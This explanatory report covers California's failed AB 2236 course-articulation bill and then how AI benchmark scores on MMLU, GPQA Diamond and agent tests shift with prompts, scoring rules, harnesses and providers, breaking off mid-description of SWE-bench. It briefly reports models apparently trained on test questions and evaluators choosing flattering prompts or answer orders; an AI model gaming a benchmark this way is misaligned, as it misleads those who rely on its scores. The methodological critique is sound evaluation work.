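It is hard to decide how much detail to put in a template, because more detail strengthens the guarantee but leaves teachers less freedom. Chemistry faculty reconvened to add laboratory content to three templates so that universities would be more likely to accept them. They tried not to prescribe particular experiments or equipment, since each college wants to keep control of its teaching.

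### AB 2236 and the 70 percent cap

Berman introduced AB 2236 in February 2026 to supply the missing agreement. The bill, as introduced, would have worked as follows:

1. By 1 July 2027, ICAS would agree on a way to articulate courses across the three systems using the templates instead of individual course review.
2. If ICAS failed, the systems' administrators would have to reach an agreement by the end of that year.
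3. From spring 2028, this would be the only articulation agreement for community college courses with common numbers.
4. The agreement could require "no more than 70%" alignment in content for two courses to count as equivalent.
5. Students would not lose credits or have to repeat courses they had already completed.

The systems would also have had to report each year how many templates they had approved or refused, and why, although UC would only have been asked to do so.

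Supporters pointed to the cost of repeated courses. The Campaign for College Opportunity, an advocacy group, cited a report by the consultancy RPK Group, which estimated that California transfer students pay an average of $5,860 in extra tuition when a college doesn't accept or apply their earlier credits. Taxpayers contribute more than $147 million for each cohort of transfer students who have to retake courses.

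### Two courses that share 15 of 20 outcomes

Like a committee's decision, a percentage rule for matching courses depends partly on judgement, because states can set the percentage differently. New Mexico calls a course common if colleges offer it under the same prefix, number, title and description, and at least 80% of its learning outcomes are the same. New Mexico State University's *Common Course Numbering Crosswalk* sets out this definition and labels a course "unique" if it belongs to only one institution.

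Suppose two calculus courses each list 20 learning outcomes and have 15 in common:

15 / 20 = 75%

New Mexico's 80% rule requires 16 shared outcomes, so these courses would not be common even if they had the same title and description. Under AB 2236, the California systems could have required at most 14, so the two courses would match. The systems could also have chosen a lower figure, such as 60%.

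This comparison assumes that California would also have counted learning outcomes, but the bill didn't define how to measure "content alignment." If the reviewer counts topics, the two Statistics 101 courses from earlier pass California's threshold. They share four of five topics, or 80%, because only the second college teaches regression. If the reviewer counts learning outcomes instead, the first college has one (testing whether two averages differ) and the second has that one plus fitting and interpreting a line. They then share one of two, or 50%, and fail the threshold.

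The overlap percentage also depends on which course is used as the total. If one course has 15 outcomes and another has the same 15 plus five more, the overlap is 100% of the first course but 75% of the second. A student who moves from the longer course to the shorter one has covered everything, while a student going the other way has missed a quarter of the material. So a percentage rule should probably use the receiving college's course as the total.

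Percentages cause a further difficulty when many courses share one number. Suppose two university courses each cover a fraction t of the same template. The smallest share of the template that both of them must cover is:

2t − 1

This holds when t is at least one half. With a threshold of 70%, the minimum overlap is 40%. Two university courses could each cover 14 of the template's 20 outcomes but leave out a different six, so that only eight appear in both. The template would then count as equivalent to both courses, even though they share less than half of its outcomes. At 80%, the minimum rises to 60%, or 12 of 20.

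### What the missing 30 percent contains

CSU's faculty senate opposed the bill largely because a percentage doesn't show which topics are missing. According to the California State Assembly's *AB 2236* (2026), a later analysis for the full Assembly, the senate objected that students could transfer without the trigonometry they need for physics or the integration they need for the next calculus course, and that future elementary teachers might lack basic number sense. In the calculus example above, the courses would still match at 75% even if all five unshared outcomes were about integration.

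The senate also argued that the bill misused a national guideline. It said the guideline's 70% figure was meant for comparing two actual courses, and that the guideline allows exceptions for accreditation and the needs of particular subjects. AB 2236 would have applied the figure to a course and an abstract template. Faculty could not have consulted the fuller course outline when a template was vague, and the ban on repeated courses would have stopped them from sending an unprepared student to a catch-up class.

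These objections are strong for degrees where each course builds on the last, but much weaker for general education. The Academic Senate of the California State University (2026) conceded in its resolution that 70% "might suffice" for general education if the descriptors were specific enough. The resolution includes no data on how transfer students perform in later courses, so it doesn't show how often the feared gaps would occur. A bill with a lower threshold for general education and a stricter one for major preparation would have addressed much of the criticism.

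At the same meeting, the senate took a far stricter position on the associate degrees that guarantee admission to a CSU campus. A template may be used for these degrees only if it includes 100% of the content in the matching C-ID descriptor. The 70% cap and the 100% rule would apply to different comparisons, but they show how widely the legislature and the faculty disagreed about how much two courses must have in common.

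Faculty were divided on the bill. *Support of Assembly Bill 2236 (Berman)*, from the Academic Senate at College of the Canyons, a community college, endorsed it in April because it would secure the agreement that community college faculty had been asking for. The California Faculty Association's *2026 Legislative Priorities* listed the union's position as "oppose unless amended", in line with the CSU and UC senates. The split makes sense, since community colleges were doing the work of repeated submissions and the universities would have to teach any students who arrived unprepared.

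### The bill did not become law

AB 2236 passed the Assembly with 78 votes on 26 May 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Postsecondary education* (2026). The Senate's education committee then approved it by six votes to one. GovBuddy's *AB 2236* (2026) reproduces the last version, from 30 June, which kept the 70% cap but softened other parts. It moved the start from spring to fall 2028 and protected articulation approvals that colleges obtain before July 2028. It also limited the protection against repeating courses to courses the student had passed.

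The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) held the bill on 13 August, which kept it from reaching a vote of the full Senate. The two-year session has since ended, so supporters would need to introduce a new bill.

The committee's list of results doesn't include reasons, but cost may have played a part. The bill had gone to the committee's suspense file, where the Senate puts bills that would cost the state's general fund more than $50,000, according to *Legislature's Appropriations Committees hold critical suspense hearings*, an article from the California School Boards Association (CSBA). The Assembly analysis had projected no new state costs because the bill would reuse money already set aside for common numbering. But in Castro (2026), the *June 18, 2026, Consultation Council Meeting Minutes*, one community college group worried that the colleges would pay a disproportionate share, and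 another noted that common numbering had already proved more complex and costly than expected.

AB 1111 remains in force without the agreement that AB 2236 would have required. Under AB 1111, the community colleges have until 1 July 2027 to adopt common numbers for all general education and transfer pathway courses. They have released 30 templates, but colleges need not offer 16 of them until fall 2027, and the third phase is still on hold. California seems likely to miss its deadline again unless the universities and the legislature move quickly.

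## MMLU: the same questions under different prompts and scoring rules

California's colleges have to negotiate what a shared course contains, but AI evaluators who use the same benchmark can usually download the same questions and answer key. This wasn't enough to make scores comparable on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), even though the test is multiple-choice. For years, MMLU was the usual headline score for a new language model.

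Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses will score about 25%. The largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of human test takers where they had exam results and an educated guess where they didn't.

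MMLU is now mostly of historical interest. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains why Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, replaced the tests on its public ranking. Models had reached the human baseline on MMLU, and some newer ones showed signs of having been trained on test questions. The new ranking used harder tests, including GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a revision with up to ten answer choices per question.

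### Three ways to run one test

In 2023, users of the original Open LLM Leaderboard ranking noticed that Meta's model LLaMA-65B had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes the investigation that followed. Meta had adapted the original MMLU code by Hendrycks and colleagues, while the leaderboard ran a harness from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab. Hugging Face also found a third version in HELM, Stanford University's collection of benchmarks.

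All three normally use a five-shot prompt, which shows the model five example questions with answers before the real one. The rest of the prompt differs slightly among them, and the scoring rules differ a lot.

| | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness, early 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line that names the subject | Yes | Yes | No |
| Label before the question | None | "Question:" | "Question:" |
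| Label before the answers | None | None | "Choices:" |
| What the scorer uses | The probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D | The model's most likely output | The probabilities of four whole answers, each a letter plus its text |

The scorers can differ in this way because a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, rather than choosing directly from a list of answers. The evaluator has to decide how to turn those probabilities into an answer.

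Suppose a question asks where the body makes insulin, and the correct answer is B. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Answer | Probability of the letter | Probability of the text, given the letter | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Liver | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| B. Islets of the pancreas | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| C. Kidneys | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.072 |
| D. Spleen | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.036 |

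The most likely next token is the word "The", with a probability of 0.40, which would begin a full sentence.

- Under the original rule the model is right, because B is the most likely of the four letters.
- Under HELM's rule it is wrong, because its most likely output is "The" and the scorer expects "B".
- Under EleutherAI's rule it is wrong, because "A. Liver" is the most likely whole answer.

EleutherAI's rule is hard on B partly because its text is longer, and each extra token usually lowers the total probability. An evaluator can correct for this by taking the logarithm of the probability and dividing by the number of tokens. If answer A has 3 tokens and answer B has 6, the results are:

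A: ln(0.135) / 3 = −0.67

B: ln(0.125) / 6 = −0.35

The model and the question are the same, but B now has the highest value of the four answers, so the model is right again.

### What the three versions did to the ranking

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three versions. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
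| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B scored 14.8 points lower on EleutherAI's harness than on the original MMLU code. Since the model was the same, the whole difference came from the evaluation settings. Hugging Face imagines someone who reproduces LLaMA-65B perfectly, tests it on the harness, compares the result with Meta's published score, and concludes that the training went wrong.

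The ranking changed too. Falcon-40B was 7.8 points behind LLaMA-65B on the original code and 3.9 points ahead on the harness. A fixed correction to the harness scores wouldn't help, because LLaMA-65B scored 14.8 points lower on the harness than on the original code, Falcon-40B only 3.1 points lower, and GPT-NeoX-20B 7.1 points higher.

The original code and HELM never differed by more than 2.4 points, even though their scorers can disagree, as in the insulin example. This is probably because the models, given five examples in the prompt, answered with a letter most of the time. Nearly all of the disagreement came from EleutherAI's version, but Hugging Face didn't vary the prompt and the scorer separately, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed. A software bug may also have contributed. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion on the leaderboard's forum, one user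 wrote that the harness had split text into tokens incorrectly for LLaMA models, and that a later version raised their scores by about 5 points on average.

EleutherAI's contributors soon changed the harness to match the original method, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard. This settled the LLaMA case, but scores saved earlier no longer matched those on the same leaderboard.

Hugging Face's later leaderboard caused a different confusion. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user reports getting 18.61 for Llama-2-7B on MMLU-Pro, where the leaderboard showed 9.57. The two figures probably describe the same answers. With ten choices, guessing scores 10%, and if the leaderboard counts that as zero, the raw score converts exactly:

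(18.61 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 9.57%

### Gemini Ultra's 90%

Google announced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) wrote that the largest, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts on the benchmark. On its product page, Google put this score beside 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and noted in a footnote that the earlier models' evaluations used different prompting techniques.

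GPT-4's score came from an ordinary five-shot prompt. Gemini Ultra's came from a longer procedure, which Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), describes:

1. The model answers the question 32 times, each time writing out a chain of reasoning first.
2. If enough of the 32 answers agree, the evaluator accepts the most common one.
3. If too few agree, the evaluator discards all 32 and uses the answer that the model gives directly, without written reasoning.

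Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 24 of the 32 chains (75%) end in C, the answer is C. If only 14 (44%) do, the direct answer counts instead. Google chose its real threshold using separate validation questions. Most of the gain came from this routing. Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% with direct answers alone and 85.0% with 32 chains alone, but 90.0% when the procedure chose between them.

The same report includes comparisons where both models used the same method.

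| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As advertised: 32 chains against five-shot | 90.0 | 86.4 | +3.6 |
| 32 chains for both | 90.0 | 87.3 | +2.7 |
| Five-shot for both | 83.7 | 86.4 | −2.7 |
| Direct answers for both | 84.0 | 84.2 | −0.2 |

Giving GPT-4 the 32 chains too reduces Gemini Ultra's lead by only about 0.9 points. If both models get five-shot prompts instead, GPT-4 leads by 2.7 points. Google's choice of method therefore mattered more than its failure to use the same method for both models in the advertisement, because Gemini Ultra leads only when it gets the 32 chains.

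One argument for Google's method is that if a model gets more questions right by reasoning several times, testing it on a single attempt may understate what it can do. But Google developed the procedure for its own model, and few customers would have paid for 32 answers to every question. Google published the less flattering results in its report, but most people who saw the product page probably never opened it.

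The claim that Gemini Ultra outperformed human experts is weaker still. Its score of 90.04% was about a quarter of a point above an expert level that Hendrycks and colleagues had partly guessed, and its five-shot score was six points below that level.

### Rerunning MMLU with one set of prompts

Mai and Liang (2024) of Stanford tested 25 models themselves for *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. They criticised Google's comparison as uncontrolled and said that many developers published too little about their prompts for anyone to repeat the tests. The Stanford scores were often close to the developers', but differed by as much as 5 points.

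On HELM, all eight models available only as commercial services scored lower than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average. Of the 17 models with openly available weights, 13 scored slightly higher. These differences changed the order of some models. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 led Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, by 78.5% to 77.6% in the reported scores, but on HELM Mixtral led by 77.8% to 73.5%.

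One explanation is that companies picked prompts that suited their own models, and another is that HELM's prompt did not suit those models. Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences where the scorer expected a letter, so Mai and Liang told it to answer with only a single letter. Anthropic's interface also rejected prompts for Claude 2 that lacked a particular format. The researchers therefore couldn't use exactly the same wording for every model. With identical wording, Claude 3 would have lost marks for the format of its answers rather than their content.

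MMLU scores for Gemini Pro, a smaller Google model, varied widely. Google reported 71.8% with five-shot prompts and 79.1% with eight reasoning chains. Mai and Liang measured 70.0% and note that another outside team found 65.2%. That team's paper, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), reports that the model chose "D" far too often and that asking for reasoning lowered some MMLU scores, so reasoning chains evidently help only in some setups.

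### OLMES and the limits of a standard

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, is the most thorough attempt to standardise tests like MMLU. It gives a complete set of rules for ten multiple-choice benchmarks, covering the wording and spacing of the prompt, the five examples, the sample of questions, any correction for answer length and how to average scores across subjects. It also explains each choice, so that other evaluators have a reason to adopt it.

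Their hardest decision was whether to score letters or answer texts. Strong models do better when they see all the choices and pick a letter. Weak models often can't use the letters, but may still give a higher probability to the text of the right answer. Gu and colleagues tracked one model through its training and found that its MMLU score on the letter format stayed near chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while scoring the answer texts already showed some knowledge. This probably helps explain why the weakest models in Hugging Face's table gained from EleutherAI's rule.

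OLMES tests each model in both formats and keeps the higher score. Two models' OLMES scores can therefore come from different formats, but each comes from the format that better shows the model's ability, and the rule for choosing is public.

HELM was also a documented standard, and six models appear in both sets of MMLU results.

| Model | HELM | OLMES |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 79.3 | 79.8 |
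| Llama 3 8B | 66.8 | 66.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.6 | 64.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| OLMo 7B | 29.5 | 40.5 |

Four of the six models have HELM and OLMES scores within half a point of each other. OLMo 7B scores 11 points higher under OLMES because OLMES uses its answer-text score, which HELM doesn't measure. Mistral 7B scores 7.4 points higher under OLMES even though both standards scored it on answer letters, and the published results don't show why. As a result, Llama 3 8B leads Mistral 7B by 10.2 points under HELM but only 2.6 under OLMES.

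A standard solves the problem for people who all use it, but nobody requires AI developers to use OLMES the way Florida can require its public colleges to share one course numbering system. Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand* reports that even builders of open models had not settled on one method, and mentions rumours that major companies used custom prompts for important tests. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says that more than two dozen evaluation harnesses now exist, and that nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 points. IBM and its partners are working on a shared format for recording results, which would at least make such differences easier to trace.

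Gu and colleagues also designed OLMES for base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They left chat prompts and written reasoning for later, but the models most people use now rely on both.

### Prompt wording and current models

Small changes to a prompt could still move scores a long way in 2025. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests that changed only the character separating the example questions, using 30 symbols such as commas and hashtags. The MMLU scores of three small open models varied by 18 to 29 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". By choosing the symbol, Su and colleagues could make any of the open models they ranked come first. These gaps are between the best and worst of 30 symbols, some of which few evaluators would use, so they overstate the typical effect. None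 of the models was a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this sensitivity to the scoring method. The researchers gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the open model Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% when the scorer compared the probabilities of the answer options. When a second AI model instead judged whether the written answers were correct, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. The average correlation between templates in their rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings.

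Rigid scoring can't explain all of the variation between prompts. Su and colleagues found that good separators also direct more of a model's attention to the relevant parts of the examples, which suggests that the wording affects how the model processes the question. When Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of answers, the verdict was the same across all 12 templates for only 73% of the questions. An average score can stay steady while many individual answers change, if the gains and losses roughly cancel.

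Current reasoning models seem much less sensitive to prompt wording. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight of them on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test with a minimal prompt, with detailed instructions on how to reason, and with an instruction to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 stayed between 97.8% and 98.0%. No model showed a significant difference. One small model's score had appeared to jump from 53% to 70% between prompts on a newer test with only 77 questions, but the effect disappeared on the larger set.

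*CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems, supports the same conclusion. Rewording the problems barely changed any model's accuracy. Several models did noticeably worse when they had to solve both versions of a problem to get credit, but GPT-5.5 lost less than a point. GPT-5.5 is the newest model in any of these experiments, but it is older than GPT-6 Astra.

Models that score near 100% have little room to vary, so Ku's result may reflect the test as much as the models. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) ran nine open models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and MMLU-Pro, under 24 variations of the prompt and sampling settings, and counted how often a model gave the same answer under all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On an easy test of film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate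 and gave consistent answers on 81% to 94% of questions. A model that is right 96% of the time, independently on each attempt, would be right all 24 times on only about 38% of questions (0.96²⁴), so the models were far more consistent than independent errors would make them.

This is only moderately reassuring for anyone comparing models. Scores become stable once most models have mastered a benchmark, but by then the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Developers compete on harder benchmarks, where the wording is more likely to matter. Scores for small reasoning models can also still be unstable. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that scores for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, changed with the random seed and the placement of instructions, and that on GPQA Diamond, changing only the order of the answer options could shift them by more than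 5 points.

For the strongest models, the amount of reasoning now seems to affect accuracy more than the wording of the prompt. When Ku switched off the reasoning phase in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the only two models that allowed it, accuracy fell by up to 8 points. Leaving the reasoning setting for GPT-5 out of a results table therefore omits more important information than leaving out the prompt.

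## GPQA Diamond: different settings, similar scores

MMLU scores could move by 15 points or more when evaluators changed the prompt and the scorer. Like MMLU, GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with a fixed answer key, and evaluators run it in different ways, but their scores have mostly agreed.

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, skilled people from other fields got 34% right, even with free use of the web and more than half an hour per question on average. Experts who had or were working toward a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after leaving out questions they later judged flawed.

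The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out.

### How four libraries run the test

The benchmark's creators published code for running it, but evaluators no longer use that code, according to Epoch AI. They have rewritten the test inside larger code libraries, four of which have these defaults:

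| | EleutherAI's harness | OpenAI's simple-evals | OpenAI's gpt-oss code | Groq's openbench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for step-by-step reasoning | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Answer format | None stated | Letter on the last line | Letter | Letter on the last line |
| System message | None | Depends on the model | None | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A system message is text that comes before the user's prompt and tells the model how to behave. In simple-evals, most older OpenAI models get a short one, two Claude models get a long one, and reasoning models get none.

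Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI found no statistically significant differences, and scores varied about as much when it repeated a single setup.

### Why a six-point gap can be chance

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the similar questions that its creators could have written. The standard error is roughly how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of such questions. For a model that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is:

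SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) = 0.030

So at 77%, the middle of Epoch AI's range, the standard error is 3 points. For the gap between two independent runs, the errors combine:

√(3.0² + 3.0²) = 4.2 points

A gap of 6 points is therefore only about 1.4 standard errors. By the usual convention, a gap is statistically significant at 1.96 standard errors, which is 8.3 points here. Epoch AI's gap is also between the highest and lowest of several scores. With four independent runs, chance alone would put the highest and lowest about 6 points apart on average.

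Many published comparisons fail the same check. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) applied this formula to models that developers had compressed to run faster. On a programming test with 164 questions, the reported effects of compression ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 6. The standard error was about 3.9 points, so the results can't show which kind of compression works best.

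The calculation for gpt-oss leaves something out, because every run used the same 198 questions. If those questions happen to be easy, they are easy for both runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this kind of luck from the variation that arises when a model answers the same question differently each time. A paired analysis removes much of the first kind by comparing two runs question by question. Questions that both runs got right, or both got wrong, say nothing about which setup is better. If b is the number of questions that only the first run got right and c the number that only the second did, the gap in standard errors is about:

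(b − c) / √(b + c)

A run that scores 80% gets about 12 more questions right than a run that scores 74%. How convincing that difference is depends on how many questions only one of the two runs got right.

| Questions where the runs differ | Only the 80% run is right | Only the 74% run is right | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 26 | 14 | 1.9 |
| 70 | 41 | 29 | 1.4 |

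Two unrelated runs would differ on about 70 questions, which gives the same 1.4 as before. Two runs of one model should differ on fewer. *Evaluation is All You Need* lists 64 runs of a mid-sized reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with only the random seed changed between runs. The scores ranged from 61.1% to 75.8% and averaged 67.4%, so a developer who published only the best run would have reported a score about 8 points above the average. I calculate the scores' standard deviation as 2.3 points, which implies that two runs typically differ on about 40 questions.

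If gpt-oss varies as much, Epoch AI's 6-point gap is borderline statistically significant. It could be clearly significant if each score was an average over many runs, because averaging removes much of the random variation. Epoch AI doesn't give the number of runs. The experiment shows no sign of the huge swings seen on MMLU, but the prompt or temperature could still have changed the scores by a few points.

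### Developers' scores against independent runs

Epoch AI also compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own, using the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that Mistral endorsed.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
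| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

For GPT-5, the gap of 1.2 points is 0.55 standard errors. If OpenAI's figure were accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 59% of the time. None of the eight gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

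Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the scores are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the GPT-5 gap is:

1.2 ± 1.96 × 2.2, or −3.1 to +5.5 points

OpenAI's figure could therefore be exactly right or about 5 points too high. The test counts a gap as significant only if it exceeds 4.3 points, and it has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 6.2 points. That 6.2 is optimistic because the test treats Epoch AI's score as the true one and ignores chance variation in OpenAI's. If both scores have the same standard error, the true gap would have to be about 8.7 points for the same chance of detection.

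A paired analysis would detect smaller gaps, but it needs each model's answer to every question, which published totals don't include. It can detect much smaller gaps if each model answers every question several times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a paired comparison of two models on 198 questions, using plausible assumptions about how much their results vary. The smallest difference the comparison would detect 80% of the time falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten.

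Six of the seven developers who published their own score reported a higher one than Epoch AI measured. Across all seven, the developers' scores were 1.1 points higher on average. The developers may have used slightly favourable settings, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight.

A third set of scores gives more reason to trust the published ones. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, which uses prompts close to those in the original paper, lists 85.6% for GPT-5, 88.1% for Grok 4 and 69.4% for Llama 4 Maverick. For each model, the three sources agree to within 3 points. GPT-5 leads Llama 4 Maverick by at least 15 points in every source, and it would still lead if the two scores came from different sources.

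### The same model from different companies

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open model, and many companies sell access to the same ones. Li, He and colleagues counted 29 of these providers in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3.1 (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026). Length limits, error handling and speed differed between providers even for models with the same name.

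Li and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, but Epoch AI did. It ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaged four runs for each, and kept everything else constant. Scores differed between providers for every model, for reasons such as these:

- Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers, in some cases because their real length limit was lower than the advertised one.
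- Some rejected requests that arrived too quickly. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then counted an error as a wrong answer.
- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting that Epoch AI sent through an intermediary, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at all three levels.

Counting errors as wrong answers can lower a score a lot. If a model is right on 80% of the questions it answers but 10% of requests fail, its score is:

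0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

Epoch AI used this rule because it wanted to test the providers. For its regular benchmark results, it nearly always makes sure no errors remain before publishing a score. Providers also did noticeably worse with a newer model, GLM-4.6, than with established ones, so the first independent scores for a new open model may be the least reliable.

Results from a different test show how large the differences can get. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a comparison by Artificial Analysis, which ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times per provider on the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition called AIME. These are the median scores:

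| Provider | 15 August 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Six providers, including Cerebras and Fireworks | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | Not listed |

CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of open models, which helps explain its score. A Microsoft employee confirmed that Azure had been running older software that ignored the reasoning setting, so every request ran at medium effort instead of high. Microsoft fixed this within days, so a report of gpt-oss-120b's score on Azure also needs to include the test date.

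Providers can get different results even when nothing is broken. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compared the programs that providers use to run models and found that accuracy often shifted by several points. Yet the models stayed in the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark, mainly because most of their scores were far apart.

The 23-point difference between two interfaces, mentioned earlier, comes from tau-bench, a family of tests in which the model acts as a customer service agent and a second model plays the customer. MiniMax (2025) reports that its M2 model scored 87 on a later version, Tau², when the software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each turn, and 64 when the software discarded that reasoning.

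MiniMax blames OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions interface, which has no way to send the reasoning back. But it says many applications also drop the reasoning when they use Anthropic's interface, which can send it back, so the choice of interface alone doesn't determine the score. MiniMax was promoting its own service, so it had a reason to highlight a large difference. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, the same change altered the score by only 2.2 points.

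### Why the scores mostly agreed

A GPQA Diamond question takes one reply and no tools, so the software has no earlier reasoning to discard, and the scorer only has to find a letter. Scores can still differ with a simple format, as they did on MMLU. Kadvani and colleagues also found published scores of 88.4% and 67.6% for the same uncompressed model, Qwen3-14B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with fixed answers. They attribute the difference to harness settings.

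The models probably matter as much as the format. Rigid scoring probably caused many of the large swings on MMLU, but current reasoning models work through a GPQA question at length and then give a letter as their answer under almost any sensible prompt.

Epoch AI's experiment varied the prompt and temperature, but answer order may matter more. Across the 20 small and mid-sized reasoning models in *Evaluation is All You Need*, reordering the option letters changed scores by 5 to 16 points, and moving the correct answer out of first place changed them by 1 to 12. Some open-source harnesses always put the correct answer first, which tends to raise the score. A simple remedy is to shuffle the answers and average the scores, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) does over ten orders.

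GPQA Diamond no longer separates the best models. On 1 September 2026, the top ten on Vals AI's list scored between 93.2% and 95.5%, a difference of four or five questions. The standard error of a 95% score is about 1.5 points. Wang found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error for two models is about as large as the standard error for one, so a lead would have to be about 3 points, or six questions, to be significant.

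Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from its main index on 4 September because models had "saturated" it. The test still separates strong models from weak ones. Vals AI's list also includes GPT-5.4 Nano at 77.5% and Mistral Medium 3.5 at 34.9%, and no plausible prompt change would close gaps that large.

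## SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench: the software and machine around the model

A GPQA question takes one reply, so evaluators have few ways to run it differently. On an agent benchmark, a model may take hundreds of actions on a computer, and the evaluator has to supply the computer, the tools and the limits. Scores for the same model can therefore differ much more.

The two best-known benchmarks of this kind mainly test programming. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and nearly half come from the web framework Django. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that an experienced engineer could fix about 90% of them in under an hour each. Terminal-Bench has a wider range of tasks, such as training a model or configuring a system.

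### From a bug report to a score

One SWE-bench problem comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user complained that its diagram tool ignores type hints, which are labels for the kind of data a function expects. An evaluator turns this complaint into part of a score as follows:

1. The evaluator starts a container, a sealed-off environment with its own files and software, and loads Pylint's code from just before the human fix.
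2. The scaffold gives the model the bug report and a list of tools, such as a command line and a file editor.
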